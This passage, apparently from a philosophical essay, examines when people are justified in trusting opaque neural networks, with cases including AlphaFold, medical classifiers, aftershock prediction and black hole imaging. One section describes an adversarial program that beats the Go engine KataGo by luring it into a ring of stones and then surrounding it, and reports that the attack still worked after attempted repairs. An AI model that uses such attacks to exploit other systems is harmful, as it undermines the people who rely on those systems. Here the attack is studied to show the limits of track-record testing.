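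The record has to come from somewhere other than the network, though. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined Roxanne, a driver who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. She looks at the gauge, believes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Her method would also give a broken gauge a perfect score. One suggested explanation of her mistake is that an investigation is worthless if it could never have produced evidence against the thing investigated. A hospital would make a milder version of this mistake if it scored a network against the diagnoses of doctors who had already seen the network's answers.

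### Computational reliabilism

In 2018, Durán and Formanek proposed computational reliabilism, which applies Goldman's theory to computer simulations. But they thought Goldman's version couldn't explain why scientists spend so much effort testing their methods, since it doesn't require anyone to show that a reliable process is reliable. So they added a second step, in which a researcher who relies on a method for checking simulations must give reasons for thinking the method works.

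Durán and Formanek name four sources of reasons to believe a program is reliable. Researchers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They can compare different models of the same thing, as one team did with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. They can look at which techniques have succeeded or failed in the past, and they can consult experts, though Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak by itself. Each of these methods needs support in turn, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the chain ends.

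Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it, and a reliable algorithm is one that gives true outputs most of the time. To make one, people have to specify, code and maintain it with the help of what Durán calls reliability indicators, which come in three types:

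- **Technical performance**, such as low error rates and good results on unfamiliar data. Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses, did badly here, because its makers had not tested the software thoroughly and its error messages were cryptic.
- **Scientific practice**, which includes the experts' skills and how well the program fits with accepted theories and concepts.
- **Social assessment**, such as debate and replication. When a system from the company BenevolentAI picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for Covid-19, other researchers warned that it might weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the team accepted limits on its use.

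No indicator is decisive, and Durán doesn't say how to weigh them when they conflict. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) applies the theory to people and AI systems working together. In its version, reliability gives people "defeasible reasons" (reasons that new information can overturn) to use an output when they act or think further.

Durán offers all this as an alternative to transparency, the view that people are justified in believing an output once someone has shown how the algorithm arrived at it. His main example is a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, roughly 1,120 of them showing people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954, which Durán treats as about 95% accuracy, though the score is strictly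 the chance that the network ranks a random photograph from the criminal group above a random one from the other group. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

Durán argues that it would be circular to justify calling a man a criminal by pointing to the functions inside the network that produced the label, because whether to trust those functions is what is in doubt. That is correct in cases like the faulty calculator, but looking inside isn't always circular. Finding that a small network adds by rotation let researchers see why its method gives the right answer, which a list of past successes could not have shown them. Looking inside can also give reasons to doubt an output. If the face network were responding to shirt collars, nobody would trust it to identify criminals, and Durán grants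 in a footnote that explanation software might reveal this kind of flaw. Transparency is therefore one good source of justification, though Durán is probably right that it isn't the only one.

The face network also causes trouble for Durán's theory. If the network really is right 95% of the time, it meets his definition of reliability, so its outputs should be justified. Durán says that they aren't, because the network has no connection to what psychologists, lawyers and social scientists know about crime. That seems to turn the indicators into extra requirements, when they were supposed to be signs of reliability. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) distinguishes a process being reliable from people knowing that it is. Perhaps the best repair is to treat the indicators as evidence about whether a success rate will last. The network did well on one collection of photographs, but without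 any theory linking faces to crime, there is little reason to expect it to do as well on photographs that somebody else collected.

That repair makes it harder to ignore what happens inside a model. *From Hallucination to Reliability* argues that computational reliabilism must either use information about the nature and sources of a model's errors, which means dealing with the model's opacity, or settle for assessments too weak for rigorous science. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, similarly counts opaque errors and the role of an artefact's internal features in its reliability among the theory's main problems.

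Humphreys has objected that reliability depends on more than how often a program is right. Suppose a face-recognition program correctly identifies 9,999 suspects and then places an innocent man at the scene of a murder. Its success rate is still 99.99%, but Humphreys thinks that one serious enough error can be grounds for no longer calling it reliable. Durán, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. But people can nearly always find a missing check once something has gone wrong. It would be simpler to say that the harm an error does affects how sure we should be before we act, while its strangeness affects what we should believe. If the innocent man looked nothing like the suspect, the program probably wasn't comparing faces the way everyone had assumed, and its earlier successes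 are weaker evidence than they seemed.

### Explanations after the fact

People who want reasons as well as a success rate can also leave the network as it is and explain its outputs with the kind of software that highlights influential parts of a scan. Critics object that such explanations are only approximate and sometimes badly wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a network behaves.

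*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that post-hoc explanations can give scientists knowledge even though they are imperfect. Scientists often use simplified models that are strictly false, and these do no harm as long as scientists know roughly where the simplifications lie. Oh therefore asks researchers to limit their claims and to treat an explanation as a source of hypotheses to test.

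Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes in which researchers used networks to analyse images of pancreatic tissue. Most research on the disease focuses on beta cells, which make insulin. But the best-performing network relied more on other hormone-producing cells and on nerve tissue, and the explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue themselves and found that clusters of hormone-producing cells were significantly closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, even after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

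The measurements justify believing this even if the software completely misdescribed the network, and anyone with the right training can follow them. After-the-fact explanations can therefore lead people to readable reasons for a new belief about a disease, but that is different from justifying the network's verdict on a particular patient. A doctor who believes the verdict because of the explanation has to assume that the explanation is accurate. Oh, drawing on Durán, answers that people should judge explanation methods by how reliable they have proved to be. This approach still depends on track records, though some of them are now those of the explanation software rather than the network.

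### Right answers that depend on luck

Vandenburgh thinks reliability may justify a belief without giving knowledge. Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays, using images of sick patients from one collection and healthy patients from another. The collections differ in how much space appears above the patients' shoulders, and the network learns to use this difference. Even if the network is usually right in practice, a correct diagnosis may depend partly on how the patient happened to be standing.

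Vandenburgh compares this with a well-known puzzle about a bus crash. If one company runs 80% of the buses in a city, someone who blames that company whenever a bus causes a crash might be right 80% of the time. But the percentage isn't connected to any particular crash, and it wouldn't entitle a court to punish the company or to stop looking for witnesses.

On Vandenburgh's account, a person knows something only if their belief couldn't easily have been false, a condition philosophers call *safety*. A true belief based on a stopped clock fails this condition because a minute later the clock would have shown the wrong time. The diagnosis also fails it if a healthy patient standing in the same place would have got the same result.

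Safety doesn't require a network to ignore everything irrelevant. Vandenburgh gives a formula that we can apply to the X-rays. Let x be 1 if the lungs show signs of Covid and 0 if they don't, and let y be 1 if there is extra space above the shoulders. The network calculates

z = x + 0.3xy

and outputs "Covid" if z is more than 0.5. For a sick patient, z is 1.3 with the extra space and 1 without it. For a healthy patient it is 0 either way. The space affects the calculation but never the verdict, so the verdict is safe.

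Testers can look for unsafe verdicts without reading the weights. One team combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients' X-rays and found that the network did worse on these images. If Vandenburgh is right, knowledge requires robustness as well as a high success rate, but it doesn't require readable reasons. Still, the team used explanation software to choose which changes to try, so reading a little of what a network does can help people find out whether its answers are safe.

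### Reliable at what, and over which cases

A network's success rate means little unless we know what the task is. Suppose 2% of patients have a certain disease. A program that always outputs "healthy" is right 98% of the time but useless. Another program correctly classifies 95% of sick patients and 95% of healthy ones. Among 10,000 patients, it correctly flags 190 of the 200 who are sick and wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 who are healthy. Only 190 of its 680 positive results, or 28%, are correct, so someone who believes a positive result will probably be wrong, even though 95% of all the program's results are correct.

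Philosophers call a broader version of this difficulty the generality problem. In Earl Conee and Richard Feldman's example, Smith sees a maple tree outside his window one sunny afternoon and believes that there is a maple tree nearby. The process behind his belief counts as seeing, as seeing a tree, and as seeing a maple in good light. These types of process may have different success rates, and reliabilists have to say which one determines whether his belief is justified.

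With a network, the difference can be large. Suppose one sorts 10,000 scans into "tumour" and "no tumour" and gets 9,500 right, or 95%. A tenth of the scans came from an older scanner, and it got only 600 of those 1,000 right. It must then have got 8,900 of the other 9,000 right:

8,900 / 9,000 ≈ 98.9%

(0.9 × 98.9%) + (0.1 × 60%) ≈ 95%

The older scanner produced a tenth of the scans, but the network made 400 of its 500 mistakes on them. When a doctor believes the network about one of these scans, the process the doctor is using is right 95% of the time if it is described as "believing this network", but only 60% of the time if it is described as "believing this network about scans from the older scanner".

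Some reliabilists would choose the description that ordinary people would give. Nearly everyone would say that Smith formed his belief by seeing the tree, and in experiments by the philosopher Martin Jönsson, people mostly agreed on such descriptions. They would probably say that the doctor formed hers because the computer told her, which gives a reliability of 95%. But this description leaves out something that greatly affects whether she is right.

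James Beebe would instead keep dividing the cases until no further division changes the success rate. That separates the two scanners, but critics point out that we could also divide the older scanner's results into the 600 that were right and the 400 that were wrong. The network would then be perfectly reliable in the first group and perfectly unreliable in the second, so "reliable" would just mean "true".

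A sensible compromise is to count a division only if people can make it before they know which answers are right and the difference shows up again in new cases. Dividing scans by type of scanner passes this test, but separating out the 400 mistakes doesn't. Narrow groups provide less evidence, though. If the hospital had tested only 1,000 scans, about 100 would have come from the older scanner, and 60 right answers would fit a true rate from about 50% to 70%. For ten scans, six right answers would fit a true rate from about 30% to 90%. So people often have to choose between a precise figure for a broad group and a rough figure for the group that matters.

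If a doctor has seen only the overall figure, and has no reason to think that a scan from the older scanner is unusual, she can reasonably be 95% confident in the verdict on it. Internalists will say her belief is justified, while reliabilists who count only similar scans will say it isn't. Even if the verdict is correct, she probably doesn't know that it is, because four in ten verdicts like it are wrong. Goldman used a similar case in 1976, in which a man driving through the countryside sees a real barn and believes it is one. Unknown to him, the area is full of fake barns that look the same from the road, so he could easily have been wrong.

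If the doctor then learns about the two scanners and sees which one produced the scan, she should lower her confidence to about 60%. That is too low for her to believe the verdict, though it may still be a reason to order another test. She is like someone who sees what looks like a red vase and then hears from a friend that it is a white vase under a red light. If she knows about the scanners but not which one took the scan, she should stay 95% confident for now, but she has an obvious reason to find out before she acts.

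### One verdict, and who knows it

Take a scan from the newer scanner that the network correctly labels "tumour". Nobody can read the calculation. One doctor found the program on a hospital computer and knows nothing about it, and another has read the test results for both scanners. The theories differ about the two doctors:

| View | Doctor who knows nothing about the program | Doctor who has read the test results |
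|---|---|---|
| Internalism | Not justified, because she has no reason to trust the program | Justified by the record |
| Goldman's reliabilism (1979) | Justified, unless she has other good evidence that should change her mind | Justified |
| Durán's computational reliabilism | Justified if the program is reliable, but unable to defend her trust in it | Justified, and able to give some of the reasons that scientists expect |
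| Vandenburgh's account | Knows only if the verdict couldn't easily have been wrong | Knows only if the verdict couldn't easily have been wrong |
| Oh's defence of explanations | Could use explanation software to find something to test | Could do the same, and compare what she finds with the record |

All five allow the second doctor to believe the verdict, at least provisionally, without following the calculation. They differ most about the first doctor, whose position resembles Truetemp's before he bought a thermometer. A hospital can avoid that disagreement by giving its doctors the test results.

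If anyone knows that the patient has a tumour, the knower could be the doctor, the network or the wider community. Reliabilism requires a knower to have beliefs, and a network that only sorts scans seems to have only outputs. The philosopher David Armstrong compared a reliable belief to a thermometer reading, but nobody infers that thermometers know the temperature. Humphreys's definition of an instrument avoids the problem by allowing the knower to be somebody else. Under this definition, an instrument provides "a basis for knowledge" of a fact if it contains an accurate representation of that fact, or of something that entails it, and a reliable process formed the representation. Language models are a harder case because, if one has beliefs, reliabilists have little reason to deny that it can know things. They don't require a knower to be able to give reasons.

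The community has a better claim to knowledge than the network. Durán emphasises that no single person has all the skills behind a reliable algorithm, and philosophers who study groups often treat a jury or a committee as having beliefs of its own. The developers and testers may know together that the network is right about 98.9% of scans from the newer scanner, even if none of them could have established it alone. But most of them have never heard of this patient, so it would be odd to say they know about the tumour.

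The remaining case is the doctor who has read the test results. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that whether a person is justified in believing what someone tells them depends partly on how reliably the speaker formed that belief. If the same is true of networks, the doctor's belief is her own, but part of what justifies it happens inside a machine, and another part is the work of people she has never met.

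## Scientific predictions whose grounds cannot be read

A doctor who has read a network's test results can still order a biopsy before surgery. But scientists often use networks for predictions they don't intend to check one by one, because checking them all would defeat the purpose of using the network. The best-known case is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

### What AlphaFold predicts and how well

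A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape affects what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Finding the shape by experiment is slow and expensive, and by 2020 the main public archive held only about 170,000 structures. By 2024 AlphaFold had predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared in that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

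Nobody knows a general principle from which to calculate a protein's shape. According to *Starting at Go*, a short history of the field, researchers gradually realized that calculations from physics alone would not be accurate enough, and by around 2010 they were turning to clues left by evolution. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together. Suppose that in most species the 12th amino acid in a chain has a positive charge and the 80th a negative one, so they attract each other. If the charges are reversed in a few species, the two probably touch. AlphaFold combines clues like this with the known structures of similar proteins. People understand why the clues are useful, but they can't follow how AlphaFold combines them.

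The main test is CASP, a blind trial held every two years. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers typically send out the amino acid sequences of proteins whose structures are newly solved but unpublished, or about to be solved, and give teams three weeks to predict the shapes. The targets are harder on average than structures picked at random from the archive. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reports that in the 2020 round, AlphaFold's median error in placing a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8. It also reports high accuracy on a large set of structures that AlphaFold can't have memorised, because experimenters released them after DeepMind had collected its training data.

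AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score estimates how well the prediction would agree with an experiment on the distances between that amino acid and its neighbours. Suppose an amino acid has 20 neighbours within 15 ångströms, and an experiment later shows how far off each predicted distance was:

within 0.5 ångströms: 12 of 20 = 60%

within 1 ångström: 16 of 20 = 80%

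within 2 ångströms: 18 of 20 = 90%

within 4 ångströms: 20 of 20 = 100%

agreement = (60 + 80 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 82.5

A perfectly accurate confidence score for this amino acid would have been 82.5. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* compared the scores with experimental results for 2.76 million amino acids and found the scores well calibrated. DeepMind counts scores above 70 as confident, and 58% of the amino acids in human proteins scored that high. Many of the lowest scores belong to stretches of protein that have no fixed shape.

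Because the score rates each part's position relative to its near neighbours, both halves of a protein can score well even if AlphaFold has put them at the wrong angle to each other. A separate output estimates that kind of error. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions directly with data from X-ray experiments. Many matched closely, but some parts with very high confidence scores were distorted or wrongly oriented. The predictions also left out other molecules that attach to a protein and can change its shape, which matters a good deal in drug design.

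### Three claims that cannot all be true

Zakharova uses AlphaFold to construct a trilemma, a set of three claims that each seem plausible but can't all be true:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that no experiment has confirmed is scientific knowledge only if it follows, in an appropriate way, from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
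3. Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of accessing it.

If AlphaFold's unconfirmed predictions are scientific knowledge, then by the second claim they must follow from a principle of protein folding that science knows. But the only candidate is in AlphaFold's weights, where no human can access it, so by the third claim science does not know it.

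Zakharova gives up the third claim. She relies on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who argues that science as a whole can know things that no individual scientist currently knows. On his account, scientific knowledge must be something that could be stated as a claim, science must have ways of filtering out falsehoods, and the result must be available for further research or decisions. A paper in a library can meet these conditions even if everyone has forgotten what it says. People could still read the paper, but Zakharova argues that this is incidental, and that a principle no human can ever read may be part of what science knows if it is properly connected to the rest of science.

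Her conclusion resembles Weinberger's idea that knowledge can exist in machines, but it is more convincing for AlphaFold's predictions than for the principle behind them. Scientists test the predictions and build on them, but nobody has tested the principle because nobody can state it. Zakharova replies that the principle guides research through the predictions, so the distinction is slight. But the networks that learned modular addition show that different procedures can give the same answers, so the success of the predictions is weak evidence for any particular principle.

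She also assumes that AlphaFold has learned a principle of folding, and leaves aside the possibility that it relies on shortcuts. There is some evidence that it does. DeepMind's researchers found that AlphaFold becomes much less accurate when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, but a real protein folds without any information about its relatives. Much of what AlphaFold has learned may therefore be how to infer shapes from evolutionary patterns in related sequences, rather than how proteins fold.

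Giving up the first claim would mean that a lot of current biology relies on something less than knowledge. We could call the predictions hypotheses, as Terwilliger and colleagues do. Zakharova thinks this would change only the name, because scientists use predicted structures in the same way as experimental ones. But some researchers do treat them as hypotheses. *AlphaFold two years on* explains that an X-ray experiment loses some of the information needed to work out a structure, and that researchers can recover it if they start with a model close to the right answer. Many now start with AlphaFold's prediction and then correct it against their measurements. Zakharova's point applies better to drug discovery, where researchers often take the predicted shape as given.

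Giving up the second claim means accepting that a good record can be enough for scientific knowledge of a particular case. Zakharova compares this to a lottery, in which someone holding one of a million tickets will very probably lose but doesn't know that the ticket will lose. She also imagines a guru who is usually right about which future discoveries will deserve a Nobel Prize, and says that nobody would treat the guru's predictions as scientific knowledge.

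Neither comparison fits AlphaFold well. AlphaFold's scores distinguish its better predictions from its worse ones, whereas nothing distinguishes a winning ticket from a losing one before the draw. Biologists also know why related sequences contain information about shape, while nobody knows how the guru does it. Long before AlphaFold, Babylonian astronomers used a cycle of 223 lunar months to work out when lunar eclipses could occur, as far as anyone knows without a theory of what caused them. Zakharova might call this mere everyday knowledge, like knowing that the sun will rise, but it came from centuries of systematic records.

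She considers a weaker version of the second claim, which would also allow predictions drawn from enough data by methods that filter out errors. She objects that this shows only that AlphaFold is reliable, which she had already assumed, and leaves a known prediction resting on an unknown principle. That is odd, but it seems easier to accept than a principle that science knows but no scientist could ever state. If we weaken the second claim this way, scientists can know a protein's shape from AlphaFold's tests and scores, both of which people can follow.

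Song, in *Examining the Reliability of AI Predictive Knowledge*, argues that AlphaFold's reliability comes from its many connections with other scientific work rather than from its predictions matching real proteins. Those connections are how people find out that AlphaFold is reliable. But a predicted shape helps an X-ray experiment only if it is close to the protein's real shape, so AlphaFold's reliability seems to depend on that match.

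### Networks that suggest what to investigate

Many scientific uses of networks avoid the trilemma because nobody treats the output as a finding. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), Duede uses an old distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, where people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, where they show that the ideas are right. Like Koskinen, he argues that opacity is harmless when a network only suggests what to investigate and people then test the suggestion by other means.

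One of his two cases comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops tangled in space. Mathematicians describe a knot partly by a whole number called its signature, which they get from algebra, and partly by geometric measurements of the space around it. They suspected that the two were connected but didn't know how. In 2021 a team that included DeepMind researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the two were probably connected.

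The team then measured which inputs most affected the network's errors, and three stood out. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured a relationship between the slope and the signature. After finding knots that broke their first version, they proved another. For every hyperbolic knot K (the type they were studying),

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) / inj(K)³

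Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, inj measures how narrow that space gets, and c is the same number for every knot. The slope is about twice the signature, and the formula limits how far it can be from that value. The proof doesn't mention the network, and it would be just as valid if the network had been right by luck.

Duede's other case concerns aftershocks. Researchers divided the ground into tiles five kilometres across and trained a network to predict which tiles would have an aftershock within a year of a large earthquake. They scored it by how often it ranked a tile that had an aftershock above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network scored 0.85. The researchers then compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three, including the maximum change in shear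 stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists hadn't thought these quantities were relevant. Duede says a theory using them has to be justified in the ordinary way, by its fit with physics and its success at prediction.

A later result makes the network look less important. In *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (2019), Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched its score of 0.85 with a single artificial neuron that had two adjustable numbers, compared with the network's 13,451. This shows that a model can be opaque even when the pattern it has found is simple. It doesn't undermine Duede's argument, since what the researchers learned about stress didn't depend on the network.

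Duede is right that a proof or an experiment can justify a claim however somebody got the idea. Opacity is still a problem at the earlier stage, because researchers who can't tell why a network selects some ideas also can't tell which good ones it has left out. As he recognises, his argument doesn't cover AlphaFold, because its outputs are themselves the findings. In such cases he thinks accuracy on test data isn't enough, and people usually need to know the rules a network follows.

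Carter disagrees in the unpublished paper *Imagine This* (2024), arguing that people can rely on an opaque network's outputs if they have constrained it properly. Carter compares this to using imagination. Someone who wants to know whether a sofa will fit through a doorway can picture it, and the answer is worth believing if they keep to the real measurements and the laws of gravity. Developers can similarly train a network to respect known laws of physics, by penalising answers that break a law or by making such answers impossible.

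Constraints help, but they may still allow many wrong answers. Suppose that a ball weighing 2 kilograms and moving at 3 metres per second hits a stationary ball weighing 1 kilogram, and that the only constraint on the network is that total momentum must stay at 6. The network could output speeds of 1 and 4, which is correct if the balls bounce perfectly, or 2 and 2, which is correct if they stick together. The law allows both, so it can't justify believing either. People need some other reason to think that the network's answer is right, and for that they have to rely on its test results.

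Carter also argues that constraints make networks more transparent, partly because developers can set some of the weights themselves. But the weights developers set in these physics-based networks mostly control how heavily training penalises each kind of error. The separate weights that turn an input into an output are as hard to read as before.

### When nobody tests the output

Drug researchers often use AlphaFold's structures without confirming them. They may use one program to choose a protein to target, AlphaFold to predict its shape and a third program to design molecules that should attach to it. They then make the best candidates and test them in a laboratory. These experiments test the predicted shape only indirectly, because a molecule can fail for many other reasons.

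How much this matters depends on what the project needs. Suppose that each of five predicted structures has a 90% chance of being good enough, and that the errors are independent. A company that needs just one of them to lead to a drug has little to worry about:

chance that all five are bad = 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

A biologist whose model of a cell needs all five to be right is in a much worse position:

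chance that all five are good = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The company treats the structures as suggestions, much as Duede recommends, even if nobody there calls them that. The biologist, who treats them as findings, should probably check some of them.

### The asthma patients who looked safe

Testing doesn't always reveal what is wrong with a prediction method, as the case of the pneumonia patients with asthma shows. In the 1990s, researchers compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, returned to it with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for a standard statistical model, on the same kind of scale as the aftershock predictions.

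The discovery that asthma seemed to lower the risk of death came from a model that learned readable rules, though Weinberger credits the neural network. Doctors recognised the pattern as an effect of intensive care. The researchers assumed that the network had learned it too, since it had trained on the same records. They decided not to use the network on patients, partly because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that no readable rule had revealed.

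More testing on the same sort of records would not have exposed the problem. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die if they get intensive care, and 20% die if they go home. The hospital's records contain only patients who got intensive care, so a model that predicts 5% will pass every test on those records. The prediction becomes wrong when the hospital acts on it by sending such patients home. AlphaFold doesn't have this problem, because predicting a protein's shape doesn't change it.

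Caruana and colleagues also showed that hospitals might not have to choose between accuracy and readability. They used the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients to train a newer kind of model, in which people can see how much each factor adds to a patient's risk. It was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried. It too had learned to treat asthma as protective, but this time doctors could see the mistake and correct it.

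### How to beat a Go program that beats everyone

A program with a long record of wins can still have a weakness that no ordinary opponent finds. KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program, trained only to beat KataGo, that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It wins mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late to save the ring. The attacking program is otherwise so poor at Go that amateurs can beat it.

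The attack could still win even when KataGo made up to ten million visits, or steps of its search, before each move. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the method and used it without a computer to beat several of the best Go programs. A person looking at the board can see the ring closing, so the winning plan isn't alien.

KataGo's developer tried to repair the program by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that after one round of repairs, researchers could still train a new attacker that won 56% of games, even though KataGo made 65,536 visits per move. The attacker used the same basic idea with a larger, more oblong ring. Another attacker led KataGo to give away two stones. The repairs lowered the win rate, but KataGo had apparently learned to deal with particular rings rather than the general danger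 of being surrounded.

KataGo's record is still good evidence that it will beat people who play in the usual way, but it never showed how KataGo would handle positions that such people don't create. The same is true of AlphaGo's victories, which Weinberger accepts as a check on its moves. If people could have read how KataGo judges whether a group of stones is safe, they might have found the gap without building an opponent to look for it.

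Natural proteins aren't selected to expose AlphaFold's mistakes, whereas the attackers deliberately searched for KataGo's. But a drug company that searches millions of molecules for the one that best fits a predicted shape may find AlphaFold's mistakes by accident. If part of the shape is wrong, the search will tend to favour molecules that fit the mistake. A network's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the cases that a search picks out.

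### Whether an opaque model can explain anything

Even a network that is always right might leave scientists without an explanation. Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model is link uncertainty rather than opacity. By link uncertainty she means a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. A network that recognises skin cancer from photographs has a strong link, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to the disease. The network that was supposed to recognise criminals by their faces has a very weak one. As Jensen explains in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2025), Sullivan thinks that until scientists reduce this uncertainty, they can learn from a network only how something could happen.

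Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that when a mistake would do more harm, people need stronger evidence that a model fits the world and more transparency about the model itself. The pneumonia case supports both claims.

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), replies that a strong link isn't enough. To understand why something happened, a person needs a roughly correct explanation, a good reason to accept it, and the ability to reason with it, for example by working out what would have happened in other circumstances. The explanation also has to contain something like a law, a cause or a mechanism. His example is a set of 32 networks that predict the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their developers built in almost no weather science. A prediction from one of them amounts to this argument:

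1. The temperature, pressure and so on have these values now.
2. The weather develops in the way that the network calculates.
3. So the temperature, pressure and so on will have those values later.

Scientists may have excellent evidence for the second premise, which leaves little link uncertainty. But the premise doesn't mention any law or cause. The network's calculation might contain one, or the network might have learned only correlations, and scientists usually can't tell which. Conventional weather simulations, by contrast, start from known laws.

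Researchers sometimes find a law inside a network. One team trained a network on planetary orbits and recovered Newton's law of gravity from it. But they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and had built in two of Newton's other laws, so Beisbart describes the result as "explanation in, explanation out". The networks that learned to add by rotation are a better example for optimists because nobody had built that method into them, though researchers had to examine the networks' internal workings to find it.

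Beisbart agrees with Sullivan that scientists can learn about the world from a network they can't read. In one climate study, researchers trained a model on past temperatures and ran it with and without the effect of human activity. It reproduced the observed warming only when they included that effect, which suggests that people caused at least some of the warming. Beisbart warns that this method works only if changing one input leaves the other causes unchanged. The pneumonia records don't meet that condition. Someone who changed "asthma" to "no asthma" in the network's input would probably see the predicted risk go up, and might conclude that asthma protects people, when in fact the patients with asthma were at lower risk because they received intensive care.

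Beisbart has the stronger case about what people can understand. If a network reliably predicts from a patient's medical records that she will get diabetes, she doesn't yet know why. But Sullivan is right that opacity alone doesn't stop research. Scientists can use the prediction to look for a cause, and they will understand the cause when they find it, even if they never understand the network.

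### Pictures of black holes

Astronomy offers a harder test, because nobody can visit a black hole to check a picture of one. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, the philosophers Juliusz Doboszewski and Jamee Elder examine the Event Horizon Telescope, a group of radio telescopes around the world that work together like a single telescope the size of the Earth. The data from these telescopes has large gaps, so many different pictures fit it, and software has to fill in what is missing. The astronomers run several programs that make different assumptions and trust only the features that all of them produce. These include the bright ring around each black hole, but not the exact positions of bright spots on the ring.

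Astronomers want to use neural networks because the existing methods are slow. Telescopes observed the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87 in 2018, but the picture from that year didn't come out until 2024. Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers can trust opaque programs for such work if they train them on data covering a wide range of possibilities, keep track of any bias, and test them on objects already studied by other means. For anything new, such as a sharper picture than the telescopes have produced before, the result must also agree with independent methods.

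In a search for asteroids, researchers trained a network on 1,488 trails that volunteers had marked in Hubble Space Telescope images. The network then found 2,487 possible new trails. Experts checked these and confirmed 1,701, or 68%. The network saved a great deal of work, but without the experts' check, the nearly one-third of its finds that they did not confirm would also have gone into the catalogue. In another study, a network trained on simulated universes could estimate the total density of matter from a single galaxy to within about 10%. It failed when the galaxy came from a different simulation, so it had presumably learned something specific to the simulation it was trained on.

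Doboszewski and Elder found the most troubling opacity in conventional simulations rather than neural networks. Astronomers use these simulations of hot gas around a black hole to interpret their pictures. They compared the simulations with 11 facts from observations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and none of their standard models matched all 11. Six experimental models did at first, but each failed at least one test when the astronomers ran it for longer. The astronomers can't tell whether the physics in the simulations is incomplete, one of the measurements is wrong, or the computer is calculating something too roughly.

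This complicates Beisbart's contrast between simulations and networks. The astronomers put the laws of gravity and of hot gas into the simulations themselves, yet they still don't understand why the results are wrong. Errors can also spread from a simulation to a program that learns from it. A program called PRIMO was trained on 30,720 simulated images and produced an image of the M87 black hole about twice as sharp as the original. Doboszewski and Elder accept the image at the telescopes' normal resolution, where astronomers can compare it with images made by other methods, but not the finer detail, which nobody can check independently.

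## Machine-written proofs too long to read

Unlike the fine detail in PRIMO's image, a mathematical proof can be checked completely, because every step must follow from earlier ones by rules that people wrote, and a computer can check them all. But AI systems now write proofs so long that no person has read them through. Mathematicians who accept a theorem proved this way have to rely on the computer's check and may have no idea why the theorem is true.

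### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians usually leave out steps they consider obvious. A formal proof includes every step, down to the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs that a computer can check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, calls it the most popular system of its kind among mathematicians. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use.

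Suppose we want to prove that the sum of two even numbers, m and n, is even. We can define "even" to mean that a number equals k + k for some whole number k. The proof then goes like this:

1. m is even, so m = a + a for some whole number a.
2. n is even, so n = b + b for some whole number b.
3. So m + n = (a + a) + (b + b).
4. By the laws of addition, this equals (a + b) + (a + b).
5. So m + n is even, with a + b as the number that the definition asks for.

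Lean turns the proof into an object that records which rule or earlier theorem supports each step. A small program called the kernel then checks this object. If any step is wrong, the kernel should reject the proof, no matter who wrote it or how they found it.

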